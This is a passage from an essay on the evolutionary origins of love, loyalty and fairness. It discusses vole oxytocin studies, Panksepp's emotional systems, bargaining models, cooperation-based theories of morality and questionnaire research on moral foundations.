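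One answer is that both came separately from the bond between mother and infant. *Seven computations of the social brain* similarly holds that, in people, the tendency to look after others and seek their company under stress is grounded in the system for attachment and caregiving. This is weak evidence about ancestry, because it mostly concerns mothers and infants and extends to friends by analogy.

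In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (*Current Biology*, August 2025), Black, Komatsu and colleagues tested friendship in voles without oxytocin receptors. Normal voles make friends within a day or two, but the mutants took longer. According to Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship*, the mutants also worked no harder at pressing a lever to reach a friend than to reach a stranger. Annaliese Beery, the senior author, told Neuroscience News that oxytocin affected whom the voles were social with more than how social they were.

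Friendship may depend on the receptor more than the bond between mates does. McHugh, an outside researcher, suggested to The Transmitter that the circuit could be especially important for friendships because they are more flexible than romantic or parental attachments. Another possible explanation is that mating is rewarding enough to make up for the missing signal, and friendship is not. In that case, friendship and pair bonding could rely on the same mechanism but respond differently when it is damaged.

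Together, these experiments rule out oxytocin as a single switch for love, at least in voles. Trials of oxytocin as a treatment for people who have difficulty with social attachment have had mixed results. These findings count less against the parental-care hypothesis, which concerns whole circuits and only needs oxytocin to be one part of them. But the mutant voles give it little direct support. They kept both their pair bonds and their parental behaviour, which we would expect whether the two shared a circuit that can run without the receptor or had never shared one. We would learn more from an experiment that abolished one bond and spared the other.

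### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotions in animals largely by stimulating parts of their brains, divided emotional life differently. In *The Archaeology of Mind* (2012), he and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems that all mammals share: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. The capitals mark them as names for brain systems rather than everyday feelings. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), which proposes starting machines off with a model of values drawn from these emotions, summarizes the systems and where they lie in the brain. Four of them are most directly relevant to love.

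| System | What it does | Brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| LUST | courtship and mating | anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | tenderness, especially towards offspring | ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | distress at separation | periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | play, which helps build friendships | midline thalamus, but less clearly located |

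Romantic love has no entry of its own in Panksepp's list of emotional systems. A man in love presumably uses four of them: he wants his partner (LUST), looks after her (CARE), enjoys fooling about with her (PLAY) and is miserable when she leaves (PANIC/GRIEF). In young animals, PANIC/GRIEF causes crying when they lose their mother. If adult heartbreak comes from the same system, part of romantic love descends from what infants feel for their mothers, and not only from what mothers feel for infants. Accounts that begin with maternal care can easily miss the infant's side of the bond.

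Critics have disputed both what Panksepp's circuits show and which emotions belong on his list. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues replied to him in *Of Mice and Men* (2007) that a circuit for a behaviour is not a circuit for an emotion. A frightened rat may freeze, run or bite, and different circuits control each of these, so finding them does not show that the brain contains a single FEAR system. Joseph LeDoux, who studied how rats respond to threats, argued in 2012 that such circuits help animals survive but do not by themselves show what the animals feel. Judith Toronchuk and George Ellis wanted to add disgust to the list, which Panksepp had treated as a sensation, more like a bad taste than an emotion.

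The table lists the ventromedial hypothalamus under both LUST and CARE, which is another reason for doubt. The two could still be separate systems, because a single region can contain many kinds of cell with different functions, but the overlap makes the number of systems depend partly on how finely one examines the brain. Barrett's objection seems most damaging if the list is meant as an inventory of human emotions. It is less damaging to the claim that mammals inherited circuits for nursing, mating and calling for a lost mother, and the argument about descent requires only that claim.

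Even if Panksepp was right to separate CARE from LUST, the two could still have a common ancestor. Systems that began as one can become distinct, just as two languages that descend from Latin can become mutually unintelligible.

### Descent is not purpose

Even if love between partners reuses the mechanisms of maternal care, that does not mean people love their partners as a means to having children or secretly regard them as babies.

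We can check whether such a love is a derived value, like Miriam's wish to be vaccinated. If a woman valued her husband only as a way of having children, she would lose interest in him on learning that they could not have any. Some marriages break up over infertility, so for some people part of the attachment may be derived. But many couples stay devoted after such news, and others never wanted children.

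Common ancestry is also a poor basis for predicting one kind of love from another. Such a prediction would work only if both kinds depended on something that still varies from person to person, so that people with more of it loved both their partners and their children more. Keebaugh and Young's experiment suggests that the number of oxytocin receptors in the accumbens plays this role in female voles, but nothing comparable is known for people. A man can be a tender father and a cold husband even if both kinds of love evolved from the same source.

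Even in voles, knowing the shared part may not be enough. In Long and colleagues' experiment, females without the receptor spent less time than normal females investigating and touching a male they had just met, while males without it spent more time than normal males doing the same with a female. The effect of losing the receptor therefore depended on the rest of the brain.

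## Fairness and loyalty as solutions to problems of cooperation

Help between friends, which Hamilton's rule does not cover, may have evolved because people tend to return favours. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) set out a model in which natural selection favours costly help between unrelated individuals and works against cheaters, who accept help but do not return it. The paper covers exchanges between people, warning cries in birds, and cleaning symbioses, in which small fish pick parasites off larger ones.

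Later theorists reduced the idea to a condition that looks much like Hamilton's. Suppose two people can help each other again and again. Each act of help costs the helper c and is worth b to the other person, and after every exchange there is a chance w that the two will meet again. If both keep helping, they can expect 1/(1 − w) exchanges, so each gains (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. Someone who takes the first favour and gives nothing gains b, but the other person then stops helping. Returning favours pays better than cheating when

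wb > c.

If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, cheating is the better strategy only when w, the chance of another meeting, is below one in three. Tom sold his car to a stranger he never expected to see again, so w was close to 0. The condition shows that reciprocity can last once it is common, but not how it started, since the first helper among cheaters would only have lost by helping.

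Trivers explained many feelings as adaptations that regulate these exchanges. These feelings include friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, parts of guilt, and "moralistic aggression", the anger people feel at cheats. Liking someone can make a person offer help, gratitude can make the recipient return it, and anger deters cheating. If Trivers is right, Anna's warmth towards Tom and her dislike of his fraud share a function, because both kinds of feeling helped her ancestors gain from exchange. But they are different feelings with different triggers, and in her case they conflict.

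### Partner choice

Reciprocity leaves open how much each side should get. Suppose two people who fish together catch 10 fish, and neither could catch any alone. If one keeps 9 and the other gets 1, both are still better off than they would be alone, so both have a reason to continue. Yet most people would call the split unfair if the two had worked equally hard.

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) traces fairness to partner choice, the competition to attract partners for joint ventures. If two boats each have one fisher who keeps 7 fish and leaves 3 for the other, the two who get 3 can leave, fish together and take 5 each. The greedy fishers then have to offer better terms or fish with each other. If everyone is equally good at fishing and loses nothing by changing partners, an even split is the only one that gives no two fishers a reason to leave their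 partners and team up. If changing partners means losing 1 fish, people will accept a share as low as 4.

People can share fairly without caring about fairness. But someone who divides the catch evenly only under pressure will sometimes misjudge how much he can get away with, and other people will hear about it. Someone who wants to share fairly makes fewer of these mistakes and attracts more partners. So selection could have led people to value fairness for its own sake, even though this value spread because it attracted partners.

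An outside option is what a person would get by walking away from a deal. People with special skills or many friends have better outside options than others, and this affects the terms they can get. The mathematician John Nash worked out in 1950 how two reasonable bargainers might take such differences into account. Suppose they share 10, and call their outside options d1 and d2. If the first gets x, the second gets 10 − x, and the two gain x − d1 and 10 − x − d2 from making the deal. Nash's solution is the x that makes the product of these gains,

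(x − d1)(10 − x − d2),

as large as possible. The gains always add up to 10 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting x − d1 equal to 10 − x − d2 gives

x = (10 + d1 − d2)/2.

So each person gets the value of her outside option plus half of whatever the deal adds.

| First person's option (d1) | Second person's option (d2) | What the deal adds | First person gets | Second person gets |
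|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The second row fits the common view that a better worker should get more, when her option is better because others would gladly work with her. The third row is harder to reconcile with common views of fairness, because a landowner with plenty of other applicants can get a starving labourer to work for almost nothing, and many people would call that exploitation. One could reply that our sense of fairness evolved among people who could usually find someone else to work with, so it still responds as if the labourer had decent alternatives. That may be right, but nobody knows what alternatives people had fifty thousand years ago, so the reply makes the theory harder to test.

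People also give more to those who need more. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, thinks human fairness characteristically lets concern for the needy override what people have earned. Under the formula, however, a desperate person gets less because their outside option is poor. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, agrees that partner choice matters but argues that it can make people more than fair. If several fishers want the same skilled partner, the one who offers her 6 fish will beat the one who offers 5. Such competition could produce generosity, which people admire but don't usually demand. Many other animals also choose their partners, so partner choice alone does not explain why humans seem to have a much more developed sense of fairness than other species.

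### Moral judgement as a bargaining calculation

Contractualist philosophers such as John Rawls and David Gauthier hold that moral rules are the terms people would agree to under suitable conditions. But nobody ever made the agreement, so it is unclear why anyone should feel bound by it. Natural selection can at least explain why people do feel bound. If those who kept to such terms attracted more partners, their descendants would act as though they had agreed to them.

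André, Debove and colleagues (2022) extend this idea from dividing fish to moral judgement in general in *An evolutionary contractualist theory of morality*. They assume that selection favours people who look like good investments for others. In any dealing, a person can take as much as possible now or take less and protect her reputation. In their two-player model, this trade-off leads people to maximise a generalised Nash product, in which the two gains can carry different weights. André and colleagues infer that the human moral sense is a device for approximating this calculation, whatever the subject.

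Loyalty could then be one of the terms of an unspoken agreement. If Anna and Tom had bargained years ago over what each would do when the other got into trouble, both would have wanted some protection and accepted a duty to provide it. Both would also have wanted limits, since neither would promise to hide a murder. The calculation also includes the buyer, because people who buy and sell cars all gain from a rule against winding back the mileage. Anna's sense that she owes Tom her silence and her sense that the buyer deserves the truth would come from the same calculation with different inputs, so loyalty and fairness would share a mechanism as well as a function.

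Even this account leaves love out. Fitouchi, André and Baumard, in *Are There Really So Many Moral Emotions?*, count outrage and guilt as moral emotions, because outrage helps people reclaim what others owe them and guilt makes them compensate others when they fail in a duty. They treat empathy differently, as a response to signs that another person's welfare affects one's own evolutionary success, the way a child's welfare affects a parent's. They add that empathy often conflicts with moral obligation. For example, a father who feels empathy for his lazy son might unfairly get him a job ahead of better applicants.

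The evidence for a single calculation is thin so far. André still lists the theory among his preprints, and a two-player model can show only that a disposition would be stable under the model's assumptions, not that people have it. Even if people's judgements matched the bargaining formula, they might reach them through several simple rules, such as "share equally", "return favours" and "stand by your friends", each of which roughly matches the formula in the situations where people use it. To tell whether people use such rules or a single calculation, we would need cases where a familiar rule and the formula give different answers.

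### Why a friend should be partial

Another family of theories starts with disputes. People in a dispute do better with supporters, so a good ally is someone who will take their side. Suppose Tom will get into ten serious disputes in his life and will be in the right in six of them. He gains 5 points each time an ally supports him and loses 5 each time an ally joins his opponents. A loyal friend who always backs him is worth 50 points, while a fair-minded friend who backs whoever is in the right is worth 30 − 20 = 10.

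The numbers are invented, but they probably understate the difference. When Tom is in the right, other people may well support him anyway, so he needs his friends most when he is in the wrong. Rivals may also hesitate to pick a quarrel with a man whose friends always turn up.

In 1996, Tooby and Cosmides described a related problem they called the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who are likely to repay, but the people who most need a loan are often the least likely to repay it. Similarly, someone who is ill or in disgrace is unlikely to be able to return a favour just when he most needs one. He would gain a lot from having friends who would help him anyway. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people therefore try to become hard to replace to a few others, who then have a stake in their survival.

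The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban tested an alliance theory of friendship in 2009 by asking people to rank their friends. People tended to give the highest ranks to friends they believed ranked them highly in return. This makes sense if friends are allies. If Anna falls out with another of Tom's friends, Tom will probably back whichever of them he is closer to, so Anna needs to know how he ranks her. It would make less sense if friends were only partners in exchange, since someone who wants a good plumber doesn't mind if the plumber prefers other customers, as long as he turns up.

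Between two friends, fairness and loyalty seldom conflict, and people want both. Anna would like Tom to split the restaurant bill evenly and to stick up for her when she quarrels with her landlord. Partner choice could favour both traits, because people look for partners who share fairly with them and for allies who favour them over outsiders. The two traits conflict when a third person has a claim, like the man who bought the car.

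DeScioli and Kurzban proposed a different function for moral judgement in 2013. They argued that when two people fight, bystanders condemn wrongs in order to choose the side that others will choose. If twenty bystanders in a village each back their own friends, they may split ten against ten, and the fight will be long and damaging for everyone. If they all back the stronger man, the fight ends quickly, but he soon rules the village. They can instead agree beforehand on a list of forbidden acts and side against whoever has committed one. Everyone can then end up on the same side, and because a different person is in the wrong each time, nobody gains permanent power.

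Baumard and colleagues argue that someone who condemns Tom's fraud shows that she would be a fair partner, while DeScioli and Kurzban argue that she is joining the side she expects others to join. DeScioli and Kurzban's theory makes loyalty and moral condemnation rival ways of taking sides, so the two would share a function only in the broad sense that both help people deal with conflict. The theory also explains why moral rules tend to be impartial and to concern particular acts, but it has trouble explaining their content. If all that matters is that everyone picks the same side, a rule against wearing green would work as well as a rule against theft. Some societies have rules that look about as arbitrary, but rules against theft and murder are far more widespread.

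### Experiments on whistleblowing

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of how people decide whether to report wrongdoing. People who cared more about fairness relative to loyalty were more willing to report it. In an experiment, the researchers asked people to write a short piece praising either fairness or loyalty, and those who wrote about fairness became more willing to blow the whistle. In a later newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues warned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

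The result fits the idea that Anna weighs two separate concerns better than the idea that she makes a single calculation, because writing about fairness doesn't change what she owes Tom or the buyer. A single calculation is still possible, though, since the essay might draw her attention to the buyer's losses and so change what she includes in the calculation.

The same researchers later studied wrongdoing people had encountered at work. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that concern for others and loyalty were the two main variables associated with whistleblowing, and were also associated with whether people raised the problem inside the organisation or took it outside. The first participants knew the survey was about ethics, so the researchers questioned another 150 people from many professions who thought they were filling in an ordinary workplace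 survey. The results were similar. But these participants were bad at predicting how much the two concerns would matter, and expected features of the organisation to matter much more. Anna's account of why she kept quiet might therefore be a poor guide to her reasons.

Alliance theories can explain why the five-year-olds in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* shielded members of their own group only when the wrong was severe. A group member who has done something terrible has more to lose, and so needs allies more. If the children had thought only about the victim, a severe wrong should have made them more willing to report anyone. Alliance theories also fit what Weidman and colleagues found in adults.

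Some researchers doubt that fairness and loyalty are the right pair to contrast. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also have to choose between loyalties, for example to their immediate colleagues and to some wider group. They find that people's decisions depend on how abstractly they think about the situation, and they suggest that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. Waytz and colleagues likewise suggested telling people who prize loyalty above everything else that whistleblowing is an act of "larger loyalty".

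The alliance theories give a reason to doubt that loyalty to the public is the same motive as loyalty to Tom. If it were, Anna's concern for the buyer might be loyalty spread over more people, and we would have counted one value as two. On these theories, selection would have favoured loyalty because a friend who takes one's side is useful in a quarrel. Loyalty to everybody lacks this advantage, because someone who is equally loyal to one's opponent is no use as an ally.

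### Seven problems of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has developed the broadest of these theories, which he calls morality-as-cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They take seven such problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They predict that people everywhere will consider the solutions morally good.

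| Problem | What people value as a result | Societies with evidence (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Helping family | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 44 |
| Exchanging favours when others may cheat | Reciprocity | 43 |
| Settling a contest by showing strength | Bravery | 32 |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Respect for superiors | 35 |
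| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 9 |
| Recognising who had something first | Respect for property | 54 |

The games behind the table differ. When people decide which side of the road to drive on, everybody gains by doing what the others do, and nobody is tempted to cheat. In an exchange of favours, each person would gain by taking the help and giving nothing back. In a bargain, both want a deal but disagree about the terms. For this reason, Curry and colleagues separate reciprocity from fairness, and they criticise moral foundations theory, a rival list of moral domains, for treating the two as one.

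Loyalty fits its row less well. Curry and colleagues treat it as a matter of coordination, where the main difficulty is predicting what others will do. But Anna knows what Tom wants from her, and loyalty matters because she is tempted to do something else. The category is also very broad, covering making friends, adopting local customs, siding with one's group in a dispute and going to war for it. A soldier who runs away can still enjoy the peace that others win, so fighting for the group looks more like an exchange in which people can cheat than like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

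To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues used an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of societies they have lived in. They took 60 societies from a sample designed to represent different regions of the world, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

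Curry and colleagues found 962 judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk were described as approving of respect for property. Every behaviour appeared in all six regions of the world, except that there were no data on fairness for one region.

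The result is impressively one-sided, but the coding rules made it easier to get. The mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as evidence that a society considered these things good. Anthropologists may also record what people praise more readily than what leaves them indifferent. Curry and colleagues did not code for indifference, though they say they would have noticed any clear case and found none.

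The evidence is weakest for fairness, which appeared in 17 paragraphs from nine societies. The coders also agreed least about it. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was 0.14 for fairness and 0.75 for property. The third coder had counted sharing in general as fairness, and so found it in 148 paragraphs where the other two did not. The intended definition covered only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, because ordinary praise of sharing could refer to relatives, friends or anybody else. So fairness may be rare in the ethnographies partly because Curry and colleagues defined it so narrowly. They also suggest that people in many of these societies dealt more with relatives, neighbours and chiefs than with strangers of equal standing.

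*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to the whole archive, adding 196 societies for a total of 256. Reading that many ethnographies by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had a computer count words. They listed words and phrases for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, with suggestions from five colleagues who already knew the theory. They then used WordNet, a database of related English words, to find more. Many of the new words were irrelevant (WordNet linked "member" to male genitalia as well as to groups, for example), so two of the researchers went through the lists and removed them.

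Alfano and colleagues again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Their results also matched the earlier hand coding well enough for them to consider the method valid. But the test was not independent, because Curry took part in both studies, supporters of the theory chose the words, and the 256 societies include the original 60. It is also hard to tell from word counts whether the people in a village admired bravery or the anthropologist did.

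The psychologist Paul Bloom was one of several scholars who published criticisms alongside the study of 60 societies. He pointed out that Curry's theory leaves open how people arrive at moral judgements. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of right and wrong, so he argued that a need for cooperation can't be enough to produce morality. He also thought that morality covers more than cooperation. When people are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, he wrote, they are hardly upset that the man is "a bad cooperator". Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may concern cooperation about sex, for example over marriage and competition for partners.

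Kurzban and Kristopher Smith gave examples of moral rules that prevent cooperation. Many people, for example, object to the sale of kidneys even though both buyer and seller might gain. They also cited an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged the two acts equally wrong. This suggests that people's willingness to help relatives and their moral judgments come from different processes.

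Smith and Kurzban cited India's ban on killing cows as another rule unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues answered that Hindus may see the cow as a mother, a badge of the group, a benefactor who deserves gratitude, or a sign of wealth. Any of these might be true, but with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, someone could probably find a cooperative explanation for almost any rule. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance which explanation applies and which facts about a society would show that it doesn't.

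Love of family, loyalty to a group and fairness share a function in Curry's theory only if we count cooperation as one problem. Counting its seven problems separately is more informative, because we can then predict when each value should matter. Alfano and colleagues compare morality to cutlery, since very different utensils can all be used for eating. They make the further prediction that each of the seven types of morality has its own psychological mechanism with its own genetic basis.

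Even if we knew that people everywhere value both family and fairness, we would not know what they do when the two conflict. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, noted that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. A later Confucian, Xunzi, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when he cannot follow both. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first.

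### How much fairness varies

Economists use the ultimatum game to measure how people divide money. One player receives a sum and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, but if he refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, however small, and a first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and they often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

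In the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost always accepted low offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players offered more than half, and others turned such offers down. The researchers linked this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

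In all fifteen societies, people behaved as if they cared about more than money. Curry and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that equal sharing is a widespread and spontaneous rule, which is reasonable because offers near half were common. But average offers differed between societies by a factor of two, so the experiments are also evidence of how much people disagree about what is fair.

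The bargaining formula does not predict these differences by itself. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so both outside options are 0 and each should get 5 out of 10. To explain why the Machiguenga kept about 7.4, we would have to suppose that the first player treated 4.8 of the money as already his, since (10 + 4.8)/2 = 7.4. For the players in Lamalera, who kept only 4.2, we would have to suppose that the second player could get 1.6 elsewhere. People may well bring such assumptions from daily life. Machiguenga families did little work with people outside the family, while Lamalera's crews could catch whales only by working together and had detailed rules for dividing them. But if we can choose the outside options after seeing the results, the formula can fit almost any offer.

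Henrich and his colleagues found that two features of a society accounted for much of the variation in offers, which tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where they gained more from working with people outside their families. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, found a related pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that had money and traded with other communities told more stories about helping and trusting others, about moral rules that apply to everyone, and about guilt, shame and anger. He offers some tentative evidence that markets caused part of this. Partner choice could explain why, since traders whom people consider cheats will lose customers to other traders. However, the stories people tell may not match how they behave.

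People can also disagree about fairness within a single game. Smith and Kurzban described an experiment by DeScioli and others in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who had done more work said a three-to-one split was fairer, and the other said an equal split was fairer. Each could defend that choice with a principle many people sincerely hold.

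## Whether the moral mind is one system or several: the measurements

Oliver Scott Curry counts seven kinds of cooperation, while André and colleagues suspect that one bargaining calculation lies behind every moral judgement. Both start from the function of morality, but people who agree about that can still disagree about how many mechanisms produce moral judgements. Psychologists have tried to determine the number by asking many thousands of people about their values, comparing identical twins with fraternal ones, and scanning people's brains while they judged wrongdoing.

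### Several foundations or one template of harm

Moral foundations theory is the best-known case for several mechanisms. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that evolution has prepared people everywhere to acquire certain moral concerns, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. Haidt, Jesse Graham and others worked with five of these foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. The theory allows for large differences between cultures. Brahmins in one Indian study thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most Westerners see nothing wrong with either, but on Haidt's view they have the same inborn readiness to care about purity, and their cultures have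 built less on it.

In 2013 Graham and colleagues listed five criteria for calling a moral concern a foundation. People should commonly use it to judge others, react to violations with immediate feeling, and show signs of being prepared to learn it. It should also turn up in many cultures, and there should already be a good account of how it evolved. None of these criteria strictly requires a separate mechanism for each foundation, so two foundations could meet all five and still share much of the same mechanism.

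The latest version of the theory has six foundations. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) divided fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match contributions. The player who did three times the work and wanted a three-to-one split was appealing to proportionality, and her partner to equality. Atari and colleagues add that the theory's founders never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, only that morality is more than one thing.

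Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think one template can explain moral judgment. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare each case with a scene in which somebody deliberately harms somebody vulnerable. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. Pushing a frail old man down the stairs should therefore seem worse than bumping into him by accident or shoving a boxer.

Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, trace this idea through philosophy, anthropology and psychology. They accept that moral judgements differ between cultures, but argue that all of them involve perceptions of harm, which combine intention, causation and suffering. Cultures can then disagree about what causes suffering and who is able to suffer. For example, a Brahmin who believed that a son's careless haircut endangers his father's soul would think it harmed the father,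 while a visitor without that belief would see no harm in it.

Gray brought the theory to general readers in his 2025 book *Outraged*, which Ethics Unwrapped's *Why Are We All Outraged* recommends as a manual for bridging political divisions. The political side of the argument rests on work such as *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, in which Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of whom people consider especially vulnerable to harm. The targets fell into four clusters, which they call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Assumptions about how vulnerable these targets are usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did.

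Haidt would say Anna's reluctance to inform on Tom and her discomfort about the buyer come from different foundations. Gray would say she is making the same comparison twice, once with the buyer as the victim of fraud and once with Tom as the victim of betrayal. Both accounts predict that she will feel torn.

Even if Gray is right about judgement, Anna also wants Tom's life to go well when there is no wrong to judge. One process for recognising wrongs could serve several separate affections, much as one sense of smell serves both appetite and disgust.

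### The dispute over purity

Purity is hard to fit into a single template based on harm, because people condemn some acts that seem to hurt nobody. Haidt used to tell students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong, and many still said so after they had run out of reasons. Haidt concluded that a feeling such as disgust can produce a moral judgement without any thought of harm.

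But Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe Julie and Mark would come to no harm, even though they were told so. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward found that people who had to answer quickly saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs than people who could take their time. If people had made up the victims afterwards to justify their disgust, those in a hurry should have seen fewer. Still, someone in a hurry may treat "Is there a victim?" as another way of asking "Is it wrong?"

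The role of intention is also hard to explain with the template. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found in 2011 that people largely excuse someone who harms another by accident, but are less forgiving of someone who commits incest without knowing that the partner is a relative. If people judged both acts by how closely they resemble deliberate harm, ignorance should excuse both offenders about equally. Dungan and Young (2011) argue that rules about harm and purity also differ in function.

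Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard proposed another explanation in *Moral Disciplining* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023) for why so many societies condemn gluttony, drink, immodest clothing, and even some music and dancing. They argue that cooperation takes self-control, because it means passing up a gain now for the sake of later ones, and that people expect indulgence to weaken self-control and so lead to adultery, violence and shirking. On this account, villagers who disapprove of a man drinking alone at home are worried that he won't turn up for the harvest.

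In one of the commentaries, Graham, Atari, Morteza Dehghani and Haidt replied that the purity foundation had always been related to cooperation, and that this does not reduce moral thinking to one kind. Their second point is sound, since values can share a function without sharing a mechanism. For the same reason, finding a separate mechanism for purity would not show that Fitouchi and his co-authors are wrong about what the rules are for.

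Imagining a drink that gives pleasure without weakening self-control could help separate the three explanations. If Fitouchi is right, people who condemn drinking should object to this drink much less than to alcohol, but if they find drunkenness disgusting in itself, they should object to both about equally. Gray's prediction is harder to state because he can count the drinker's future victims, family or soul as harmed. That flexibility lets his theory cover cases such as the Brahmin son, but makes it hard to refute unless researchers measure whom people see as harmed before asking what they condemn.

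### What the questionnaires find

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each of the five foundations. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is when they decide whether an act is wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history".

Researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of dimensions, or factors, that could explain why some answers vary together. If people who think children should be loyal to their country also tend to think that everyone should defend it, one factor can summarise both answers. The comparative fit index measures how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations between answers. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming that the answers are unrelated, and researchers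 usually want at least 0.95.

Graham and colleagues tested the original questionnaire on 34,476 people in 2011. Five factors fitted better than one or two, but the fit index was only 0.824. Zakharin and Bates (2021) collected the results of later studies in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, and none that fitted five factors to the full questionnaire reached 0.88. The five factors fit better in shorter versions of the questionnaire. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* used a short form and reports that the five factors held up across 30 societies.

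Zakharin and Bates then built a better-fitting model from the answers of 2,271 people in Britain (2,039 after they removed inattentive ones) and replicated it in four other samples, with 11,496 people in all. The model needed seven foundations. It kept care and fairness intact but split purity into purity and sanctity, and loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. It also needed broader individualizing and binding factors, a left–right "tilt", and a general factor underlying all the answers. Each side of the dispute can therefore cite the best model of the old questionnaire, since it has both several dimensions and a general one.

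Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire instead. They tested 116 statements on 3,360 people in five countries, then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 others. The final version has 36 statements, six for each of the six foundations. Six factors fitted the combined answers very well, with a fit index of 0.979, and a stricter test across the 19 samples gave 0.896. Equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

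This is good evidence that "fairness" is a name for at least two concerns. It is weaker evidence that there are six mechanisms, because Atari and colleagues dropped 14 statements for relating to more than one factor. This is normal when writing a questionnaire, but it removes the statements on which the foundations overlap. Some of the remaining statements also mean nearly the same thing. One is about the virtue of compassion for those who are suffering and another is about the virtue of caring for people who have suffered, so we would expect the answers to correlate whatever the structure of the moral mind.

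The loyalty statements have little to do with Anna and Tom. Three are about one's country, two about one's community and one about a sports team. The three about country relate strongly to the loyalty factor, with weights between 0.70 and 0.83, while the one about teammates has a weight of only 0.10 and fits the authority factor better. None of the six mentions a friend, and none of the care statements mentions anyone the person loves, so a low correlation between these scales would not show that loyalty to a friend and love for him are separate.

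The weights for the purity statements are just as uneven. The statements about chastity and virginity have weights of 0.84 and 0.79, but one about preferring natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones has a weight of only 0.25. If a single fear of contamination explained the answers, we might expect them to correlate more closely. The pattern fits a concern with sexual restraint better, as Fitouchi and his co-authors would expect, though it could also come from religious teaching, since purity had by far the strongest association with religiosity.

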